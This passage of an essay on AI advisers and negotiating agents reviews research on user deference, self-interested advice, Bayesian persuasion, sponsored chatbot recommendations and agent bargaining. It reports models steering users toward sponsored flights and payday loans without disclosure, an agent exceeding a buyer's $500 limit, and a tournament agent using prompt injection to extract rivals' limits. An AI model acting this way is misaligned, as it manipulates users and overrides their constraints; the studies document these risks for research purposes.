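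A change of mind may be an improvement, and the lives at stake in Wolff's study were imaginary. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Without reading the conversations themselves, they used AI classifiers to find those that might lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic when the paper appeared.

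In the clearest cases of handing over decisions, users asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner, appeared to send its text word for word, and came back for the next message. Some of these conversations ran to more than 50 exchanges and included instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Other users asked the assistant to judge a relationship ("am I wrong?") and accepted its description of a partner as toxic or manipulative. Users seldom argued with the assistant's judgement, and in most of these conversations they had asked for it.

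Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were most common on subjects where the user's own values mattered most. They made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent on health and wellness, and less than 1 per cent on software.

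A classifier can detect that a user asked for a script, but not whether the script expressed what she wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues therefore call most of their findings "potential" and looked separately for signs of harm. They found that in 0.018 per cent of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's words and then showed signs that the action did not fit their values, for instance by writing "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message rarely return to tell the assistant. The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

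Users' ratings were a poor indicator of potential harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. It was still above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

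### Telling informed reliance from deference

Sharma and colleagues think deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. They point out that children rightly defer to their parents, and that some adults choose to give another person authority over them. Our driver can also follow good advice without losing control. If she follows the program because it has been right on nearly every trip, her own judgement about what to trust still determines what she does. She has given up effective control only to the extent that she would follow the program just as readily if its advice were bad. We can't detect this by counting how often she follows good advice, so a test has to include some bad advice.

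The most direct test compares how often people follow the same adviser when it is right and when it is wrong. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model persuaded 78 per cent of people when its final answer was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. That gap of 15 percentage points was less than half the 32-point gap for human advisers. In the first experiment, where people had little confidence in their own answers, wrong answers persuaded slightly more people than right ones (82 against 76 per cent), though the difference could be chance. Those participants had almost no ability to judge the advice.

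People who cannot judge a single piece of advice may still judge the adviser. A visitor to a city can't tell whether a suggested route is good, but she can stop using a program that has made her late four times. Researchers can test this by varying the adviser's record and seeing whether reliance changes with it. In the third experiment, reliance changed with the record by 46 percentage points when people got feedback, and did not when they got none. This kind of control is weaker because it works only after the adviser has made mistakes, and only if people find out about them.

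Both tests need a correct answer. Where there is none, researchers can advise one group to do something and another group not to. If 70 per cent of the first group do it and 40 per cent of the second, the advice determined the choice for at least 30 per cent of people, who would have followed it either way. This measures effective control quite directly, but it doesn't distinguish people who weighed a good reason from people who simply complied.

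In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer, without reasons. This changed 17 per cent of minds, compared with 42 per cent for a conversation, so most people who changed their minds after a conversation were probably responding to what the assistant wrote and not merely to being told the answer. Their reliance was still not informed, because the assistant argued only for false answers. A full test would also have to vary the quality of the reasons to see whether weak ones persuade fewer people than strong ones.

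Records of real conversations rarely allow these comparisons, because they contain only one version of the advice, seldom include the user's first judgement, and usually don't show what the user did next.

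## Advisers with interests of their own

The assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues argued for wrong answers because researchers had told it to. The owner of a commercial adviser can have a lasting reason to steer people. The operator of our driver's navigation program has one when it earns a fee for every car on the motorway. If the driver uses the program every morning, however, the operator also has to consider her later trips, because she may ignore the program after losing time by following it.

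### A choice of roads every morning

Azaria, Gal and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, call such a relationship a choice selection process. In each round, the program receives the state of the world, such as the day's traffic, and recommends one option. The person doesn't know the state and may choose any option. Her choice and the state determine a cost for each side. The program has both sides' costs and the probability of each state. She doesn't know the program's costs or what the options she passed over would have cost her.

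In the first experiment, 123 people recruited online chose among four roads to work. They earned more for spending less time travelling, while the program's goal was to save fuel. On average, the fastest road took 52 minutes and used 8 litres, and the most economical took 72 minutes and used 4, but conditions varied from day to day. After each trip there was a 96 per cent chance of another, which makes 25 trips on average. Participants knew that the program's goal differed from theirs and could review all earlier advice, choices and travel times.

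The program has to predict how past advice will affect the person's next choice. Azaria and colleagues modelled her as if she kept a record of costs for each of the four roads and a fifth record for following the advice. Recent trips count most: a trip two days ago counts half as much as yesterday's, and a trip ten days ago a tenth as much. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Each record then gets a weight W, which shrinks as the recorded cost grows. The probability that she takes the recommended road is

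(W(recommended road) + W(advice)) / (W(advice) + the sum of W for all four roads).

In an invented example, each of four roads has a weight of 1, and following the advice adds a weight of 2 to the recommended road. She takes that road with probability 3/6, or 50 per cent. If a few slow trips on recommended roads reduce the weight of following to 0.5, the probability falls to 1.5/4.5, or 33 per cent. At a weight of zero it would be 25 per cent, the same as for any other road. This model fitted 2,250 choices by 90 people better than three others, which assumed steadily fading memories, a memory of only seven trips, or a plain average of past costs.

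### How selfish the advice should be

Azaria and colleagues then had the program recommend the road with the lowest value of

(1 − w) × the person's cost + w × the program's cost,

after dividing each cost by its average to make minutes and litres comparable. They call this a social utility function, and the weight w the program's selfishness. At w = 0 the program recommends whatever is best for the driver, and at w = 1 whatever saves the most fuel.

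Suppose an average trip takes 50 minutes and 5 litres. Today road A takes 40 minutes and 6 litres, and road B takes 50 minutes and 4 litres. Road A scores 0.8 + 0.4w and road B scores 1 − 0.2w, so the program recommends B if w is above one third. If B took 70 minutes, it would score 1.4 − 0.6w, and the program would recommend it only if w were above 0.6.

The researchers simulated 10,000 drivers for each value of the weight w from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and chose the weight that resulted in the least fuel use, 0.58. The driver's time matters in this calculation only because drivers who lose too much of it stop following the advice.

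They compared this adviser with several others. One used a weight of 0.29, obtained by simulating a simpler kind of driver who mostly takes the option with the best record and occasionally tries another at random. Another was meant to approximate the ideal policy by simulating many possible futures before each recommendation.

| Adviser | Fuel per trip (litres) | Time per trip (minutes) | Advice followed |
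|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Best for the driver (w = 0) | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Best for the program (w = 1) | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Social, w = 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Simulated futures | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| Social, w = 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

Purely selfish advice saved 0.32 litres a trip compared with no advice, while the adviser with a weight of 0.58 saved 1.12 litres. The selfish adviser recommended the most economical road every day, but people took it only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen at random. In the model, each slow trip on a recommended road counts against following advice, so people become less likely to follow later recommendations, including those that would benefit both sides. The published rates are averages over all rounds, so they don't show how quickly the selfish adviser lost influence.

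In one pair of rounds, the program first recommended a road that used 4.19 litres and took 18 minutes over one that would have used 3 litres and taken 43 minutes. The person accepted. In the next round it recommended a road that used only 1.6 litres but took 31 minutes, and the person accepted again. The program applies the same weight every day and does not use its history with the current user, so it was not building up goodwill to draw on later, although the sequence looks that way. The goodwill comes from the formula, which allows a little more fuel use whenever the driver would otherwise lose a lot of time.

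Azaria and colleagues write that an adviser of this kind can benefit both sides. With a weight of 0.29, drivers saved over seven minutes a trip and the program still saved fuel. With a weight of 0.58, the program saved more fuel, but drivers did no better than without advice. Drivers could ignore the program, which kept them from losing much but didn't get them a share of the gains. The researchers expect the best weight to shift towards the user when the relationship is likely to last longer. By the same reasoning, a program could give less weight to the interests of a tourist who will use it for a weekend.

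### Turning down the air conditioning

The second experiment let people follow advice partly, which corresponds to a weight on advice between 0 and 1. Another 272 participants each set the climate control of an imaginary car 25 times, choosing a power level from 1 to 10. They could see how hot the car was. Their score was twice their comfort, which ran from 0 to 10, minus the power they used, while the program's only goal was to use less power.

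If both sides were perfectly rational, the selfish program would always recommend level 1 and the user would learn nothing from its advice, but real users reacted differently.

| Adviser | Average power level | User's score | Exact advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 12.29 | – |
| Best for the user | 5.20 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Always recommends level 1 | 4.44 | 11.26 | 19.5% |
| Markov decision process | 4.36 | 11.65 | 33.8% |
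| Social | 3.95 | 11.02 | 34.5% |

Purely selfish advice kept some of its effect here. People seldom chose level 1, but they used about 15 per cent less power than people without advice, presumably because many moved part of the way towards it. The social adviser cut power by 24 per cent, significantly more than any other adviser. Its users also scored lowest, below even people with the purely selfish adviser, though the paper doesn't test that difference. People followed its exact advice almost as often as they followed advice designed for their own benefit, so no one could have inferred from the acceptance rate whose interests the program served.

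The simple weighting also beat a Markov decision process, the method Friday used to schedule meetings. That method took about 12 hours to solve this small problem, and Azaria and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on an imperfect model of people. They also considered adjusting the weight to each user's acceptance rate, but warned that users might then feel manipulated.

### Honest advice that is worth nothing

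Drivers who took the road adviser's more selfish recommendations ended up about as well off as drivers with no adviser. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove that an adviser can keep all the benefit of its information even if it never lies and the person it advises never makes a mistake. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to carry out and must report the results to a judge, but the same reasoning applies to a shopping assistant.

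Suppose a product suits 30 per cent of buyers. A buyer gains 1 from buying it if it suits her and loses 1 if it doesn't, so she buys only if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to suit her. Without advice, nobody buys. The adviser can find out whom the product suits, and announces that it will recommend the product to everyone it suits and to three sevenths of those it doesn't.

Of every 100 potential buyers, the adviser recommends the product to the 30 it suits and to 30 of the other 70. Buyers who get the recommendation know this rule, so they work out that the product has a 50 per cent chance of suiting them, and they buy it. The other 40 know that it doesn't suit them. The adviser therefore sells to 60 people, twice as many as the product suits, even though it has told them exactly how it decides. Since 30 of the purchases are good and 30 are bad, buyers gain nothing on average.

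The rule works because buyers' beliefs only have to be right on average. Here 60 per cent of them believe that the chance is 50 per cent and 40 per cent believe that it is zero, which averages to the original 30. The adviser gives the buyers it loses complete certainty, and gives the buyers it wins only just enough evidence to buy. In general, if the product suits a share m of buyers and they buy at a belief of at least t (with m below t), the adviser should recommend it to a share

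m(1 − t) / ((1 − m)t)

of those it doesn't suit, and it sells to m/t of all buyers.

The table compares four rules. The last column is for buyers who don't know the rule and buy whatever the adviser recommends.

| Share of unsuited buyers who get a recommendation | Chance that a recommended product suits | Sales per 100 informed buyers | Gain to informed buyers | Gain to buyers who trust every recommendation |
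|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 | +30 | +30 |
| One seventh | 75% | 40 | +20 | +20 |
| Three sevenths | 50% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 30% | 0 | 0 | −40 |

A buyer could do better by being harder to persuade. If she could credibly refuse to buy unless a recommendation was at least 75 per cent reliable, the adviser's best rule would be the one in the second row, and buyers would gain 20 instead of nothing. She would lose nothing by refusing a recommendation that was only 50 per cent reliable, but she would be tempted to accept one that was 60 per cent reliable.

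### When the rule is secret or can change

The result assumes that the buyer knows the rule, that the adviser is bound by it, and that the buyer reasons correctly from these facts. In a review, Kamenica (2019) repeats that the theory concerns people who understand how the information they receive was produced and respond to it rationally.

An adviser that isn't bound by a rule and can decide case by case has an incentive to recommend the product to everyone. Buyers expect this and ignore the recommendation, so sales fall to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with rational buyers, an adviser without a binding rule never does better than one with the best binding rule. They think binding rules are fairly common. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling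 anyone. A company's software also follows a rule, but the company can change the software overnight, so buyers have reason to treat the rule as binding only if someone outside the company can check it.

If buyers don't know the rule, the adviser can do far better than the theory allows. If the adviser recommends the product to everybody, buyers who believe that every recommended product suits them will buy it 100 times out of 100. They then lose 40 on average and would have been better off without an adviser. In the theory, the right to refuse guarantees that advice leaves buyers no worse off, but only if they know how the adviser decides.

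Buyers may also weigh losses and gains differently. Robertson analysed a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor gains from persuasion even if this aversion is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. Similarly, an adviser that follows the best rule makes the buyer just confident enough to buy. If the rule is set for a buyer who needs to be 50 per cent sure and she actually needs to be 55 per cent sure, the adviser sells nothing.

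### Worse advice for the user's own good

An adviser that serves only the user's interests can also have a reason to recommend something other than the best choice. *When Suboptimal Rules* (Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues, 2015) argued that programs should sometimes give worse advice because people reject the best advice when it seems unreasonable. *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* (Levy and Sarne, 2016) tested whether this still works when people use the same adviser many times.

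Their 500 participants each played 25 rounds of a game about buying a used car. The car is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the seller, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows the value. It is worth x times as much to the buyer, who can repair it cheaply. The buyer makes one offer O, and the seller accepts if the offer exceeds the car's value to him. He accepts with probability O/1000, and the cars he gives up at that price are worth O/2 to him on average, so the buyer's expected profit is

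(O/1000) × (xO/2 − O) = (x/2 − 1) × O²/1000.

If x is below 2, every positive offer loses money on average, and the best offer is zero. If x is above 2, the best offer is $1,000. Most people find both answers absurd. When x is 1.5, they typically offer between $500 and $750, because they overlook that the seller keeps the good cars and sells the bad ones.

When x is 1.5, an offer of $600 loses $90 on average, and an offer of $300 loses $22.50. This buyer would therefore save an average of $90 by following advice to offer nothing instead of $600, and $67.50 by following advice to offer $300. The advice to offer $300 is worse, but it would save her more on average if she is over a third more likely to follow it than the advice to offer nothing.

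Levy and Sarne designed an adviser that starts by recommending intuitive offers of $300 when x is below 2 and $700 when it is above. Its recommendation then moves $30 closer to the best offer each time, reaching it after ten rounds of each type. People followed this adviser 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one that recommended the best offer from the beginning. Average profits with this adviser were 55 to 71 per cent higher than in the other groups, which included people with no adviser. In the last rounds both advisers recommended the same offers, but people still followed the gradual one more often.

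Participants had not learned how the game works. Before seeing the advice in each round, they entered the offer they intended to make, and these offers were no better at the end than at the beginning. The gradual adviser had made people more willing to trust it but no better at judging its advice. The same gradual approach would presumably work for an adviser that moved $30 at a time towards the offer its owner preferred. Every recommendation also began with the words "The best advice I can give you is", which was true of the early offers only if read loosely.

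Elmalech and colleagues designed their adviser for a single round. Over 25 rounds, its users earned less than people who always got the best advice, the reverse of the single-round result, but they were more satisfied. Levy and Sarne found little correlation between satisfaction and profit in general. They tested only one game, chosen because people are known to misjudge it, so the case for giving worse advice is weaker where the best choice looks sensible.

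### Assistants with sponsors

Companies that run language-model assistants now face a version of the choice of w. Google introduced ads into the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), when a company sells both ads and subscriptions, a better assistant can make its ads more valuable, but users also lose more when ads interfere with the assistant's answers. The paper also reports that US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

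In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The operator's hidden instructions mentioned a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines, and the model had to help a user choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

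Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, with rates from 17 to 81 per cent. In another test, when the user asked to book the cheaper flight, the open models still brought up the sponsor's flight in 42 per cent of trials, and didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72 per cent of those. When the models had instructions to promote payday lenders and the user described financial distress, the open models mentioned such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models in all 200.

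These rates depend on details of the measurement. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, the program that classified the answers ran out of space while reasoning and returned nothing, which produced a sponsored rate of 4.7 per cent. After the correction, their rate for GPT-4o was 45 per cent, still below the roughly 71 per cent in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model since then.

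They also found a simple defence. If the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1 per cent of trials, and the OpenAI models never did. The request makes the assistant display the prices before it recommends anything. But it helps only users who suspect they need it, and the researchers don't expect price comparisons to solve the problem with payday loans.

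No human chose a flight in either study, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

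| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

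Talking to a model instead of searching made little difference by itself. All participants were free to choose their book, but instructing the model to persuade them raised the share who chose a sponsored one by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat. The instruction therefore determined whether at least a third of these participants bought from a sponsor.

The models seldom invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and added warnings and reservations when describing the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had criticized the others or described them flatly. These tactics arose in each conversation and were not assigned, so they may not have caused people's choices.

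The labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. The labelled group took part in a separate round of the experiment about two weeks later, and the study was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so the labels may have had a smaller benefit. The theory of Bayesian persuasion also suggests why a label might achieve little. A buyer who reads the label learns that the adviser has an interest in the sale, but to discount the recommendation correctly, she would also need to know how often the adviser recommends books that don't suit her.

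The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of influence. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Between 30 and 39 per cent of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants in the persuasion groups learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction, but the offer only tested whether people valued the book at more than a dollar, not whether they would have preferred a different one.

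Each participant also shopped only once. In the route experiment, drivers who followed selfish advice saw their travel time after every trip, and many stopped following the advice. But a shopper may take weeks to discover that a book is disappointing, and fewer than one in four of the shoppers whom the models openly tried to persuade had noticed any bias they could blame for a bad choice.

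## Negotiating with a computer and through one

In a negotiation, the decision right is the right to accept a deal for one side, and who holds it depends on the software's role. A buyer whose program has accepted a price may have to pay it, whereas a shopper who dislikes an assistant's recommendation can still choose another book.

### Three roles for the software

| Role of the software | Example | Who can accept for the human's side |
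|---|---|---|
| Supports a human negotiator | A program suggests counter-offers to a buyer | The buyer |
| Is the other party | A retailer's program bargains with a human supplier | The supplier (the program accepts for the retailer) |
| Represents the human | A buyer's program bargains with a seller | The program or the buyer, depending on the mandate |

Support systems are the oldest of the three in practical use. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) cite one, Inspire, and observe that people using such systems mostly make the decisions themselves. The software acts as an adviser, so it can still influence what they decide.

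The second role has become common in purchasing. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers on a large scale. A supplier can refuse such an agent's offers, as he could a human buyer's. A person hands over some of her own right to accept offers only in the third role.

### The price between two limits

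Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 euros for a second-hand laptop, and the seller will accept as little as 80. These are their reservation values, the worst deals they would accept. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 80, so any price between 80 and 100 benefits both, and they have 20 euros to divide.

Neither side knows the other's limit, so each opens with a favourable offer and then makes concessions. Let the buyer's agent open at 60 and the seller at 120, and let s be the share of the available time that has passed. The seller comes down steadily, asking 120 − 40s, and the agent offers

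60 + 40sᵏ.

The number k determines how the buyer's agent concedes. If k is 1, the agent also concedes steadily, and the two sides meet at 90 euros after three quarters of the time. If k is 3, it concedes little until late and pays about 86. If k is 1/3, it concedes early and pays about 94. The buyer's only instruction, a limit of 100, is the same in all three cases, but the developer's choice of k changes the price by almost 9 of the 20 euros at stake.

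Holding out is risky because the stubborn agent needs 86 per cent of the time to reach a deal. If the seller loses patience after 80 per cent, the steady agent has already bought the laptop and the stubborn one gets nothing. Real negotiators follow less regular paths. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues model concessions with an S-shaped curve and use it to compare the timing and rigidity of offers by people and four language models.

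### Commit, ratify or report

The buyer's mandate sets her limit and determines whether the agent can bind her to a deal. Suppose the mandate is "a laptop for no more than 100 euros", and the agent's operator earns a commission on warranties. The seller would accept any of three deals.

| Deal | Price | Worth to the buyer | Her gain | Operator's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone | 84 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
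| Laptop with warranty | 97 | 102 | 5 | 4 |
| Older laptop with warranty | 99 | 90 | −9 | 6 |

An agent authorized to commit to a deal can accept any of the three offers, because they all fall within its mandate. If it serves its operator, it buys the older laptop and leaves the buyer 9 euros worse off than if she had bought nothing.

An agent that must seek ratification can reach only a provisional deal, which takes effect if the buyer approves it. If the agent also lists every deal the seller would accept, the buyer picks the laptop alone and gains 16.

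A third agent also needs her approval but reports only the deal it recommends. It can't get her to approve the older laptop if she knows what it is worth. It can recommend the newer one with a warranty, and she will approve, because a gain of 5 is better than no laptop. Nobody has lied to her and she is free to refuse, but the operator has determined the outcome by leaving out the deal at 84.

Ratification thus protects her from deals that are worse than nothing, but not from a deal that is worse than one she never saw. An agent that recommends only one deal can secure whichever deal its operator likes best among those she prefers to no deal. She could refuse and hope for something better. If refusing brought her the 84-euro deal with probability q and otherwise nothing, it would be worth 16q, and she should refuse if q is above about 31 per cent. But to work this out, she would need to know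 about the deal the agent left out.

Baarslag and colleagues come close to the second design. They note that a negotiator for a union or a company can usually make deals only within certain margins, and needs a way to refer anything else to a higher authority. They propose pairing each human with an agent that does most of the bargaining and brings back more than one possible agreement for comment and new instructions. They leave open when and how often the initiative should pass between the two.

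A mandate also fails if the agent doesn't keep to it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models bargain as buyer and seller over real consumer products to see what might go wrong when agents trade for people. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a case in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900, which Stanford HAI treats as a failure to respect the user's constraint. Part of the trouble may be that "hoped to spend" can mean a target or a limit, and a negotiator needs to know both. But even a clear limit depends on the model following it if it exists only as an instruction. Keeping only $500 in the payment account would cap spending even if the model ignored the instruction.

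### Arguments that change the limits

So far the two limits have stayed fixed while the offers moved. In argument-based negotiation, a party also gives reasons meant to change what the other side believes or wants. The seller might say that the laptop has a new battery. If the buyer thinks a new battery is worth 10 euros, her limit rises to 110, and she may accept a price of 105. She gains 5 euros if the battery is new, but if it isn't, she has paid 105 for something worth 100. Her reservation value didn't protect her in that case because the seller had already raised it with the false claim.

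Negotiation becomes more complicated when an agent represents the buyer. If the agent has a fixed limit of 100, false claims about the battery can't make it pay more, but it also has to reject a good deal above 100 when the claim is true. If it may raise the limit whenever it finds an argument convincing, the seller only has to persuade the agent. If it has to ask the buyer first, she keeps the decision, but she hears the seller's argument only as the agent relays it.

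Software can also do the arguing, but Rosenfeld and Kraus began with an agent that suggests arguments to a person in a discussion, described in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*. They analysed more than 130 human discussions and 140 questionnaires. Established argumentation theory, a formal method for working out which arguments survive objections, predicted people's choices poorly. Their own model predicted them with 76 per cent accuracy.

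Their later agent, SPA, argues with people directly. It plans what to say to persuade them by combining a formal model of arguments, machine learning and a relative of the Markov decision process that Friday used to schedule meetings. In two field experiments with a total of more than 100 people, SPA persuaded significantly more of them than a simpler agent did. It also did no worse than people trying to persuade each other, although experiments of that size could miss a moderate difference.

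The people in these experiments could reject every argument. But such a program chooses arguments for their expected effect on the listener, and the most effective argument may not be the best reason. If the program bargained over the laptop, nothing would lead it to mention the worn keyboard.

### People and agents at the same table

Contests between people and negotiating programs are older than today's language models. The Program on Negotiation, a joint centre of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, says Johnathan Mell led the Human Agent League, a branch of an annual competition for negotiating agents, from 2017 to 2021. Mell also built the online platform it ran on.

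Recent comparisons suggest that language models now bargain about as well as capable people. In *PieArena* (2026), which uses realistic cases from a negotiation course at a leading business school, GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction and been coached just before the task. Wrapping the models in additional software helped the weaker ones a great deal and the strongest ones much less.

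In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents play the same multiplayer trading games. Within their own groups, people and language models made similar total gains but used different strategies, with the models making more cautious proposals. The statistical agents gained the most and made aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected.

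Totals within a group don't show who would gain at whose expense if a person negotiated with a model. A more skilful opponent cannot make the buyer pay more than 100 euros, but it can push the price towards 100. Her right to refuse still protects her as much as before, but she has less influence over the price. She could restore the balance by using an agent of her own, provided it has accurate information about what she wants.

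### What the agent has to know

In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues wrote that truly autonomous negotiators were still rare in practice, partly because an agent has to learn its user's preferences, which people often can't state and don't have the patience to explain. Preferences also change over weeks or months, so an agent that keeps using old answers will pursue goals its user no longer has.

They recommend asking fewer questions at the start and more during the negotiation, when the agent can estimate what each answer is worth. Suppose fast delivery costs 8 euros, and the agent thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at 20 euros or at nothing. Without asking, the agent should pay for it, because its average value is 10 euros, for an average gain of 2. If the agent asks first, it pays only when the buyer values delivery at 20 euros, so it gains 12 euros half the time, or 6 on average.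 Asking therefore adds 4 euros to the average gain, and the agent should ask unless the buyer would mind the question more than losing 4 euros. This applies Horvitz's comparison of acting and asking to a purchase.

A price limit covers only the terms of a deal, but people have other preferences too. Baarslag and colleagues cite research by Jared Curhan and others, who found that people's acceptance of an agreement depends on its terms, how they feel about themselves afterwards, how the other side treated them, and how the agreement affects the relationship.

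Users also hesitate to give up control, which Baarslag and colleagues see as a dilemma. An agent is useful only if it can make a real difference without its user, but people will give it that freedom only if they understand its reasoning and the possible consequences. The researchers suggest that the agent should show its user the range of possible outcomes, as ride services do with price bounds, while staying unpredictable to the other side. The user should also be able to set principles for how the agent bargains, such as whether it may lie. They report that lawyers may, to some extent, lie for their clients, and that people care less about fairness when they negotiate through a human representative. Some early research suggests that people may behave more ethically when they negotiate through a computer.

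They conclude that the user should take responsibility for the agent's objectives and principles. This is reasonable if she chose them. Our laptop buyer chose a limit of 100, but never saw the number k that determined how the agent conceded.

### A tournament of agents

In February 2025, an online competition tested what kinds of instructions make an agent negotiate well. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, who wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same language model. In total, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. In the chair negotiation, the parties could only divide a fixed sum, but in the two contract negotiations they could increase the total value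 by giving way on the points that mattered least to them.

A separate model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding of the other side) and dominance (being forceful about one's own interests). Warmer agents earned more for themselves in both kinds of negotiation when those that ended without a deal were counted. They earned more because they reached deals more often, not because they got better terms. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents. For example, a hypothetical agent that reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations and earns an average of 9 per deal earns 8.1 per attempt, while one that reaches a deal in 70 per cent and earns an average of 11 per deal earns 7.7.

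Dominant agents claimed more of the money in the chair negotiations and got better terms when they reached a deal, but their talks ran longer and broke down more often. One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its counterparts ended talks with it so often that it also did badly at claiming money.

Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too. Curhan, who helped run the competition, warns in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and so has to keep negotiating.

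Another agent, "Inject+Voss", got its counterparts to reveal their limits. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, with a promise that the sender would not see the answer. Hiding commands in text that a language model will read is called prompt injection. A buyer's agent that complied would reveal the limit of 100 that she had set to protect herself, and the seller would then have little reason to accept 90.

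Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, although an earlier version of the paper ranks it in the bottom 4 per cent for the impression it left on counterparts. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation, and its prompt included safeguards to keep the other side from seeing these notes. Without such safeguards, the other side may discover the limit an owner has set and push her deals close to it, and she may never learn why.

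### Who has the better agent

All agents in the competition ran on the same model, but in real markets people will have agents of different strengths. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more, or about $20 on a $1,000 phone, than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how unequal agents trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each talked with Claude for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system. They could bind their owners to deals without approval, and nobody could step in once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total,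 and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and told participants only afterwards which run was real. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. An Opus agent sold one person's broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

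The price estimates compare only items that sold. Anthropic acknowledges that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Assigning the models at random makes the extra deals more convincing evidence that the stronger model helped.

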